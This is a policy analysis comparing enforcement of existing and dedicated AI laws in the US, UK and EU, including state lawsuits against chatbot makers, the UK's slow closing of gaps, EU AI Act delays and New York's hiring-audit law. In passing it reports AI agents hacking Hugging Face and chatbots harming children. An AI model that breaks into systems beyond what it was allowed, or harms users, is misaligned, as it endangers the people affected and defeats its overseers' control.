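State attorneys general have their own consumer and civil rights laws, and most are elected, so they don't answer to the president. Massachusetts's July 2025 case against the student lender Earnest best fits the idea of states replacing federal enforcement. The state alleged that Earnest's model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for this effect. Massachusetts applied a disparate-impact theory to an AI lending model less than three months after Trump told federal agencies to drop such theories.

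Texas acted before the change of government, so its case is not an example of a state stepping in afterwards. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general thought the figure was probably inaccurate. In a settlement in September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known risks. It denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. This was an AI-claims case, but patients' safety was also at stake.

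In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that the company's chatbots had harmed children. This case and the lawsuit that eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October mean that states, not federal agencies, were the first to sue chatbot developers over harm to users.

Other states have mostly explained how their existing laws apply to AI. Connecticut's attorney general did so in a 2026 memorandum that covers civil rights, privacy and unfair trade laws, among others. Like the 2023 federal statement, the memorandum is guidance and not a formal action. New Jersey went further in December 2025, when it adopted binding rules on disparate impact that cover automated hiring tools.

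The states therefore took over some of the enforcement, so a person's protection now depends more on where she lives. They did best on deception and child safety, where Republican and Democratic attorneys general agree. Few have brought a discrimination case about an algorithm. They also can't easily replace the CFPB's examiners, because federal law largely reserves the routine inspection of national banks to federal officials.

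### Washington against state laws

The administration has also tried to limit what the states can do. Trump's April 2025 order told the attorney general to look for ways that federal law or the Constitution might override state laws on disparate impact. On 11 December 2025 he signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Finally, it called for a federal law to replace state AI rules, except those on child safety.

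An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. Only Congress, a valid federal rule or a court can do that, and none of them appears to have stopped attorneys general from using general consumer protection law against AI companies. Existing law has been safer from cancellation than dedicated AI laws, which are easier to identify and target. Existing state discrimination laws are more at risk than consumer protection laws because the April 2025 order also covers them.

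### Growth and the British regulators

Britain's change was gentler and began earlier. The Deregulation Act 2015 lets ministers require regulators to consider economic growth in their work. That duty took effect for many regulators, including HSE, in 2017, and the Conservative government extended it to Ofcom in May 2024. The FCA has had a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness since 2023. Labour kept these duties, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the data protection regulator to have regard to innovation and competition. Parliament approved all of these changes, whereas Congress did not approve most of the American ones.

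The duties do not tell a regulator to drop any particular case, but ministers also have informal influence. In December 2024 the prime minister and two colleagues wrote to the main regulators asking for ideas to support growth. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. The CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI six weeks later.

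The CMA's earlier decisions suggest that Gurr's arrival does not explain its decision on OpenAI, although the timing looks suspicious. In 2024, under Bokkerink, the CMA looked at partnerships between Microsoft and Mistral, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, and decided each time that it had no grounds for a merger investigation. Its decision on OpenAI continued that pattern. The CMA also kept enforcing consumer law, opening its first eight cases under its new powers ten months after Gurr arrived. None of them concerned harm from AI, but the CMA had no such cases before he arrived either.

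The same problem makes it hard to judge the other British regulators. The two clearest formal actions over AI in Britain, the ICO's against Clearview and Serco, both came before the 2024 election. Since then the ICO and Ofcom have opened investigations into Grok but have not reached a finding. A fall from two cases in about two years to none so far could be chance, and the Grok investigations suggest that regulators under pressure to support growth will still act when a scandal is large enough. Growth policy may have reduced the number of less publicised cases, but there is no record of those.

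### Would a dedicated AI law be safer?

In the United States, presidential orders, internal memos and votes by two commissioners changed what existing statutes meant in practice, without requiring a vote in Congress. This is a serious problem for the position that existing law already covers AI, because its defenders rely on statutes that Parliament or Congress passed long ago and that remain in force. The Supreme Court made such changes easier in June 2026 by ruling that a president may remove FTC commissioners over policy differences (American Banker).

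A dedicated AI law could still go unenforced after a change of government, even if it were more specific than existing law. Title VII explicitly prohibits unjustified disparate impact, yet the EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints. A dedicated law also needs an agency to apply it, and a government can replace that agency's head or cut its budget.

One advantage of dedicated laws is that they can put detailed duties in the statute. The EU had to pass an amendment to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the Parliament and member states voted on it in public. The CFPB withdrew its advice on algorithms without needing a vote. If Congress had written that advice into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders would still have to follow it, though they might take it less seriously if they did not expect anyone to check.

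The protections that lasted best in the US were those that did not depend on a single federal agency. Mobley can keep suing Workday because Title VII gives workers their own right to go to court, and Massachusetts could pursue Earnest because it has its own enforcers. Legislators can put such rights into a general law or an AI law. They can also let people challenge a regulator that does nothing, as the GDPR does by allowing someone whose complaint gets no response within three months to take the data protection authority to court. The AI Act lets people complain to market surveillance authorities but gives them no similar right, so on this point the older, general law protects people better.

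## What governments did when gaps were found

Defenders of existing law accept that it has gaps but promise to fix them one at a time with narrow laws. Three dates help to test that promise for each gap: when the harm became public, when a law dealt with it, and when somebody first enforced that law.

### Looking for gaps

In 2023 the Commons science committee asked the government for a regulatory gap analysis, a systematic check for AI harms that no existing law or regulator covers. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, later promised the committee legislation to fill any gaps. When Onwurah asked on 25 February 2026 whether anyone had completed the analysis, Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" across AI, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript. His department had examined online safety, found one gap and acted on it.

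Narayan said the government also found gaps by listening to the public and campaign groups, and through regulators' routine reviews of their own rules. Onwurah asked if every regulator had reviewed its rules for AI harms. Narayan could not answer for regulators outside his department, and agreed that he was less confident about other sectors.

That leaves out some areas where critics expect gaps. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has introduced his own AI bill, asked in the June 2026 debate, published on Parallel Parliament, what happens in a field with no competent regulator. Routine reviews can't help there because nobody carries them out. By September Narayan had a post in the Cabinet Office and attended Cabinet, which made it easier for him to ask every department. The government does not appear to have published a cross-government review since.

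### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

The only gap Narayan's department found was the one that kept Ofcom from acting against the standalone Grok app. Suppose two companies offer homework chatbots. One searches the live web for answers, so the Online Safety Act covers it. The other answers only from what its model learned in training, and pupils cannot share the results with each other. If both chatbots encourage a depressed teenager to harm herself, Ofcom can act only against the first company.

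The danger became widely known in October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The Act probably covered Character.AI itself, because its users can share the characters they create. But the case drew attention to what companion chatbots could do, and in November Ofcom wrote to technology companies explaining which chatbots the Act did and did not cover. More than a year later, after Ofcom had already encountered the gap with Grok, Narayan still described it to MPs and peers as "a theoretical possibility".

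On 2 March 2026 ministers tabled a clause in the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The bill became law on 29 April, 58 days later. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) acknowledged the Act's "uneven application" to generative AI.

On 18 March the Lords voted for a tougher law that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the legislation as passed gave it the power to do so.

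The clause lets ministers make regulations that bring more AI services under the Act, but it puts no duty on any company until they do. Hanson and Levitt argued that leaving the details to regulations would allow the government to consult people and still move quickly. The consultation opened on 8 December 2026, more than seven months after the bill became law. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026) reported that ministers were asking how to close the gap, not whether to. They propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom, which could include image generators and AI agents. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations should follow later that year, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026).

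Even then, Ofcom may not be able to act at once. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but Ofcom could not enforce its duties on illegal content until March 2025, 17 months later. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027. Ofcom told a Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence and hear from companies before it decides (quoted in Graham Smith, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, 2026). If the chatbot regulations pass in mid-2027 and Ofcom again needs 17 months, enforcement would begin in late 2028. Ofcom could move faster this time because it can adapt the codes it has already written.

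Meanwhile, eight in ten British children now use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and some of the children use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

As Hanson and Levitt described it, the new power is limited to illegal content and the use of AI to commit crimes. The Online Safety Act already requires social networks to protect children from some legal material too, such as posts that promote eating disorders, but a standalone chatbot that coached a 13-year-old through an extreme diet might still fall outside the rules.

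### Tools for making abuse images

Child abuse images made with AI were already illegal in Britain because Parliament extended the law to realistic fakes in 1994. Existing law worked well against people who made the images. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images.

Existing law worked less well against people who supplied the tools. Someone could adapt an image model to produce abuse images and pass it on without committing a clear offence, as long as they supplied no images with it. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, reported more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark web forum in a month. Ministers announced an offence covering the tools in February 2025, and it became law in the same Act as the chatbot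 power, two and a half years after the charity's report. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the Act also targets tools that generate intimate images, and both offences apply to companies as well as individuals. No prosecution under either offence appears to be public yet.

Existing law had also hindered prevention. A developer that tested whether its model could make abuse images risked committing a crime if it did. In November 2025 ministers proposed letting authorised testers do this work.

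The government may also be slow to bring a law into force after Parliament has passed it. Sexualised fakes of adults had been notorious since 2019, when an app called DeepNude offered to undress women in photographs. In June 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create such images without consent, but the government had not brought the offence into force when people began using Grok to make them six months later. It did so in February 2026, after the resulting scandal.

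### Ten years of live facial recognition

The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. The gap in the law was easy to find. In July 2019 the Commons science committee asked the government to stop police trials until Parliament had passed a legal framework. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

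The government responded by revising a code of practice on surveillance cameras, and police forces rewrote their own policies. The government did not consult on a dedicated legal framework until December 2025, more than nine years after the first trial. The consultation closed in February 2026, and no law appears to have followed. When the High Court rejected Thompson and Carlo's case in April, the judges were still assessing the Met's own policy rather than a statute on facial recognition.

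The courts arguably closed the gap themselves. The 2020 ruling made police forces limit where they used the cameras, and by 2026 the judges thought the Met's limits were clear enough. But the courts tested each set of limits only because somebody sued, and the police can change their own policy more easily than a statute. The government may also be slower to close a gap when its own police forces benefit from it, although one example can't establish that.

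### The postponed AI bill

Ministers have known about a larger gap since at least February 2024, when the previous government accepted that developers of the most capable models might need binding duties. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's planned laws, Labour promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, Rijo reported.

Hersey (2026) wrote in January, in *The UK has everything it needs to regulate AI. So will it?*, that it was no longer clear when the promised bill would appear, if at all. A month later Lord Holmes (2026) pointed out that ministers rejected both a general AI law and sector-specific laws, yet had indicated that frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the planned AI sandbox would each need legislation. At the launch of his paper, Gaia Marcus, who runs the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that "wait and see" would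 turn into a game of whack-a-mole.

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Instead the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create sandboxes across the economy. In the June debate Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, worried that rules suspended for a trial could be permanently removed if the trial succeeded.

Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. In a letter on 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government's public position changed little. On 28 September Lord Wood of Anfield, a minister, repeated that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use, with targeted action where required (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier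 AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and the government missed the 14 November deadline to reply. On 1 December ten campaigners and researchers, including the heads of Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter, published by the Open Rights Group as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), called for a bill with duties at every stage of an AI system's life. It also called for ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain signed in 2024. Narayan had told the committee in February that he saw no significant obstacles to putting the convention into effect, only a great deal of work. The government does not appear to have replied to the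 committee since the letter.

Burnham had set out his own priorities the day before, when senior MPs questioned him at the Commons Liaison Committee. The AI Security Institute had just written to him about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go (quoted in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also promised a Cabinet committee on AI and a cyber security law, but the plans listed there did not include an AI bill. Two days later,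 Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that a dedicated British law would have to wait for international agreement.

There is a good argument for this order for frontier models, because most of their developers are in the US and China. But international agreement may never come. In September President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", hours before Burnham spoke there in favour of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The argument also doesn't explain the delay over the harms that most concerned the human rights committee, since Britain doesn't need a treaty to make British employers tell applicants that software is ranking them.

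### Europe's rules on compensation

The EU faced the same choice between a narrow fix and a broader reform when it considered compensation for people harmed by AI. The European Commission identified the problem in February 2020 and proposed two directives in September 2022.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sue over someone's carelessness. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and could sometimes have presumed that the company's fault led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission gave the example of a job applicant who suffers discrimination in a recruitment process that uses AI, so the directive might have helped someone in Nadia's position in an EU country. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

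The other proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, was adopted in October 2024. It replaces a 1985 law that left doubt about whether software counted as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by defective software won't have to prove that its maker was careless. If an AI app tells a diabetic to inject far too much insulin, for example, she can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If the software is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that it was defective or that the defect caused her injury, provided she shows that this is likely. The maker can also be liable for a fault that develops after the sale, when the system learns or the maker updates it.

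The new directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not compensate people for being wrongly refused a job. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business. EU legislators modernised the rules for harms that product law already recognised, but dropped the proposal that would have helped with discrimination.

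### How long the patches took

| Gap | Harm became public | Law | Months from harm to law | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbots (UK) | October 2024 | Power in April 2026; regulations due in 2027 | 18, for the power alone | None possible yet |
| Tools for making child abuse images (UK) | October 2023 | April 2026 | 30 | None known |
| Making sexualised fakes of adults (UK) | June 2019 | June 2025; in force February 2026 | 72 | Not known |
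| Live facial recognition (UK) | August 2016, first police trial | None known | More than 120 so far | None under a dedicated law |
| Duties on the most powerful models (UK) | February 2024, when ministers accepted the case | None | 34 so far | None |
| Compensation for faulty software (EU) | February 2020 | October 2024; applies from 9 December 2026 | 56 | Too early |

The starting dates are debatable, since specialists may know about a harm long before it makes the news, but moving them by a few months would not change the pattern. The quickest fix took a year and a half and has not yet imposed a duty on any company.

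Patching has worked best for abuse images, where the images were already illegal and almost nobody defended the tools. It might be quick enough for harms with obvious victims, particularly if a suitable bill is already before Parliament. Even 58 days would be too long for a harm that nobody can undo, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Patching also does little for people like Nadia, who do not know that software rejected them and so cannot tell a minister about the gap.

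Parliament caused little of the delay over chatbots. About 780 days passed between the Florida lawsuit and the opening of the consultation, and the clause was before Parliament for only 58 of them. Most of the rest passed before ministers asked for the power or after they had it. A government that wanted to close gaps faster could start with the review that MPs requested in 2023 and set itself a deadline for using each new power.

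## Whether dedicated AI laws have been better enforced

The thin enforcement record under existing law supports critics' case for new AI statutes only if such statutes are better enforced. Two have been in force long enough to examine. The EU AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023.

### How much of the EU AI Act applies

The EU planned to phase in the Act's duties by August 2027, but changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The table shows the original dates listed by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and the later dates for high-risk systems from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

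| Start date | What starts | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses, including social scoring, inferring emotions at work or school, and building face databases by mass copying of photographs | In force; fines possible since August 2025 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force; the Commission can fine developers since August 2026 |
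| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people they are dealing with AI and to label deepfakes | In force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material; marking of output from image and text generators already on sale in August | In force for three days |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit and education | 16 months later than planned |
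| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 12 months later than planned |

The Act has therefore changed little so far for people in disputes over jobs or credit. If Nadia had applied for a job in Lyon, the Act would eventually have required the employer to tell her that software was ranking her, and the supplier to check its data for bias and keep records. These duties now start in December 2027.

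The bans that already apply are narrow, and most companies can obey them by staying out of a few lines of business. Clearview is an exception, because the Act expressly forbids the mass copying of face photographs its product depends on. European authorities no longer have to argue from general data protection principles that this copying is illegal. But the clearer rule would not make it easier to collect a fine from a company in New York.

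The newest ban could make more difference. According to the text in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers selling or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Regulators investigating Grok under older laws have had to ask whether X assessed its risks properly. Under the ban, an authority could focus on what the system produces, and the standalone Grok app would have no obvious way to avoid the rule. The ban does not apply to the images people made last winter.

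On paper, the Act also fills several of the gaps that British MPs listed for the most advanced models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office can demand information and test models itself, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. But the Commission gave developers a year's grace before enforcing these duties, so by 5 December its power to fine them was only 125 days old. That is less than half the time it had spent on its unfinished Grok investigation, and too short to judge the Act by whether the Commission has fined a model developer.

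### Who will enforce it

National authorities enforce most of the rest. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems and punishes breaches, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that carry out outside checks. A week before the deadline, most member states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*.

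Many states were still late ten months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit which runs a widely used guide to the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 states had designated both kinds of authority. Twelve, including Germany, France, Spain and Poland, had done so only in part, and six had designated neither. The European Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against late states, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

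The count of nine probably leaves out some states where an authority can act. Spain set up a specialist AI agency in 2023 and made it a market surveillance authority, but the institute classed Spain as partial because its notifying authority was still only a proposal. The count may also include states whose authorities fall short of the Act, which requires them to be independent and to have enough money, staff and equipment. A decree naming an authority doesn't show that it meets those requirements. Hungary, one of the nine, gave the market surveillance role to its minister for enterprise development.

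Other counts differ widely. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, September 2026) identified 72 bodies with a role under the Act in the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, put the number of such authorities about fifty times higher and considered that member states had met their obligation. The most likely explanation is that CMS included the many existing inspectorates for toys, lifts and other products, which may one day have to inspect a product containing AI.

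Most of these bodies are not new. According to Cabas Arráiz, two-thirds of the countries have divided the work among existing regulators, such as data protection, finance and telecoms authorities. Ireland has divided it among 15 of them. A dedicated AI law can therefore give existing regulators more to enforce instead of replacing them.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office a bigger enforcement role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. The Commission had proposed putting the office in charge of systems built on general-purpose models, which could help with a product like Grok. If the same company makes both the model and the chatbot, one well-staffed office in Brussels may enforce the law better than a national authority that its government has yet to appoint.

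### What rights bodies can ask for

Article 77 of the Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, a separate power to demand the documents that the Act makes companies keep about high-risk systems. If the documents don't settle whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

This would have helped in several of the equality cases. The French Defender of Rights, which is on France's list, had to rely largely on a campaign group's experiment when it ruled on Meta's job advertisements. An equality body looking into a CV-ranking program could ask for the developer's test results before anyone sued.

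All 27 states have named their Article 77 bodies, 213 in total by the institute's figures. Belgium, Germany and Spain each list 20. Ireland lists nine, including its human rights and equality commission. Latvia lists only its ombudsman and Hungary only its data protection authority, so the Hungarian office that handles discrimination complaints does not have Article 77 powers. States probably found this easier than appointing market surveillance authorities because it mostly meant sending the European Commission a list of bodies that already existed.

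For now, though, the right of access has little practical use, because companies do not have to produce the documents about hiring or credit systems until December 2027. Article 77 also provides no dedicated funding, so a small equality body will have to find someone who can understand the documents.

In May 2026 Chambers expected enforcement to move towards foundation models, high-risk systems and transparency failures. Only the high-risk category has been postponed to the new dates, but it covers most of the decisions about individuals that equality bodies deal with.

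### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is smaller and older, and researchers have studied its effects closely. It forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses.

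The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose software scores 600 men and 400 women, and 330 of the men and 170 of the women score above the median. The rates are 55% and 42.5%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.77, just under four-fifths.

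The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.2 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would not have caught the age limits in iTutorGroup's software.

The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test. Two banks could buy the same ranking program, and only the one that gave the ranking more weight than the interview would need an audit.

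### Why silence does not prove a breach

A few months after the law took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

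The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily all break the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may still be looking for an auditor, or have put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Some may send the notice only to people who apply, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many don't. The sample also leaned towards the professional jobs that Cornell University's graduates take.

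Employers' replies show how much the law depends on their own judgement of whether it applies. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, an effect of the law that would not appear in a count of audits.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market fell short of that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A company has a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the company for discrimination, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

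Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern in a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications, though much of it may fall outside the law. Most audits showed no ratio below 0.8, but many left out applicants whose race or sex the employer did not know. If those applicants did worse, some tools that appeared to pass could be below 0.8.

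### What the enforcer did

The commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that it had not received many complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

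Six months later the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed the agency's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement ineffective. Complaints were missing partly because calls to the city's 311 helpline often didn't reach the agency. When the auditors called to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never got there, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had also found only one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies.

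That second finding makes it hard to attribute the enforcement record to a lack of money alone. Both teams had the same public documents. The agency had its own enforcement workbook and an arrangement to get expert help from the city's technology office, but used neither when it judged possible violations. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency never tested whether its complaints system was detecting problems with hiring tools. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better routing of complaints.

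No penalty against a named employer under Local Law 144 appears to be public. That may change under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who appointed Sam Levine, head of consumer protection at the FTC under Khan, to run the agency and gave it more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI stressed enforcing laws the city already had. If cases follow, the law's wording will not be the reason, because it is the same as it was under Mayuga.

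### Other American laws

Colorado's law went further than New York's. Passed in May 2024, it required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, so it would have covered the supplier that Nadia probably could not reach. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators delayed it until the end of June 2026, so nobody could enforce it for its first two years. The president's December 2025 order on state AI laws singled it out for criticism.

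Illinois amended its general human rights law instead. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, may not use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group, and must tell workers when they use AI for decisions about them. The state postponed the detailed rules on how employers must tell them. Under Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, applicants will learn the AI tool's name and purpose and where its data came from, but legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give them the main reasons for a rejection.

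No completed case under an American state law on AI in general appears to be public. The nearest equivalent comes from Texas, which has regulated the commercial use of face scans and other biometric data since 2009. The state first sued under that law in 2022, accusing Meta of running facial recognition on Facebook users' photographs without consent. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than all the European data protection fines on AI companies combined. Illinois has a similar law from 2008 that also lets individuals sue, and Facebook had already paid $650 million to settle a claim by its users there.

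### More time, or the same shortage

Supporters of dedicated AI laws can fairly say that most are too new to judge. The biometric laws suggest that a specific statute can be very effective once someone uses it. In the EU, the duties most likely to produce cases about individuals have not yet taken effect, so it would be odd to count the lack of such cases as a failure of enforcement.

But New York's law is more than three years old, so its newness no longer explains its enforcement record. The evidence there fits the argument about resources quite well, because the city gave a new and technical job to an agency without expertise or extra money. But more money would not change the fact that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, or that rejected applicants cannot sue under it. The Illinois biometric law lets people sue, so its enforcement does not depend on a regulator's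 willingness to act.

The slow appointment of authorities in the EU probably reflects a lack of political will, since naming a regulator takes a government very little effort and most states still missed the deadline. Some may have been waiting to see what the Omnibus would change.

Even without penalties, New York's law has led some employers to publish audits of how their hiring software treats different groups. Older laws had not done this, and almost no employer published such results before 2023. The 116 audits are incomplete and probably flattering, but a British applicant like Nadia has nothing comparable to look up.

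### What a fair comparison needs

A raw count of cases favours old laws, because they have been in force longer and usually apply to far more organisations. In an invented example, a discrimination law that covers a million employers has led to 40 cases over AI in ten years, and a new AI law that covers 500 developers has led to three in two years. The old law has more than 13 times as many cases, but it produced only 0.004 cases per thousand organisations per year, compared with three under the new law. If only a tenth of the employers use AI and the rest are left out, the old law's rate rises to 0.04, and the new law's rate is still 75 times higher.

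Laws should also be compared at the same age. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million eight months after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and any fine under the AI Act's bans will have taken longer. This comparison is still a little unfair to the AI Act, because the French authority had enforced an earlier data protection law for decades and did not have to wait for a government to appoint it.

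The number of organisations that a law covers is harder to find. Nobody knows how many New York employers use a covered tool, so nobody can calculate a rate of enforcement or compliance. The EU Act will help a little, since developers of many high-risk systems will have to register them in a public database. But private employers that use those systems will not have to register, so the EU will still know less about who uses hiring software than about who sells it.

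Hiring will offer the best test after December 2027, because the EU AI Act, Britain's Equality Act and New York's law will all apply to similar software. Researchers could then compare how many employers and suppliers each authority oversaw and how many it acted against over the same two years.
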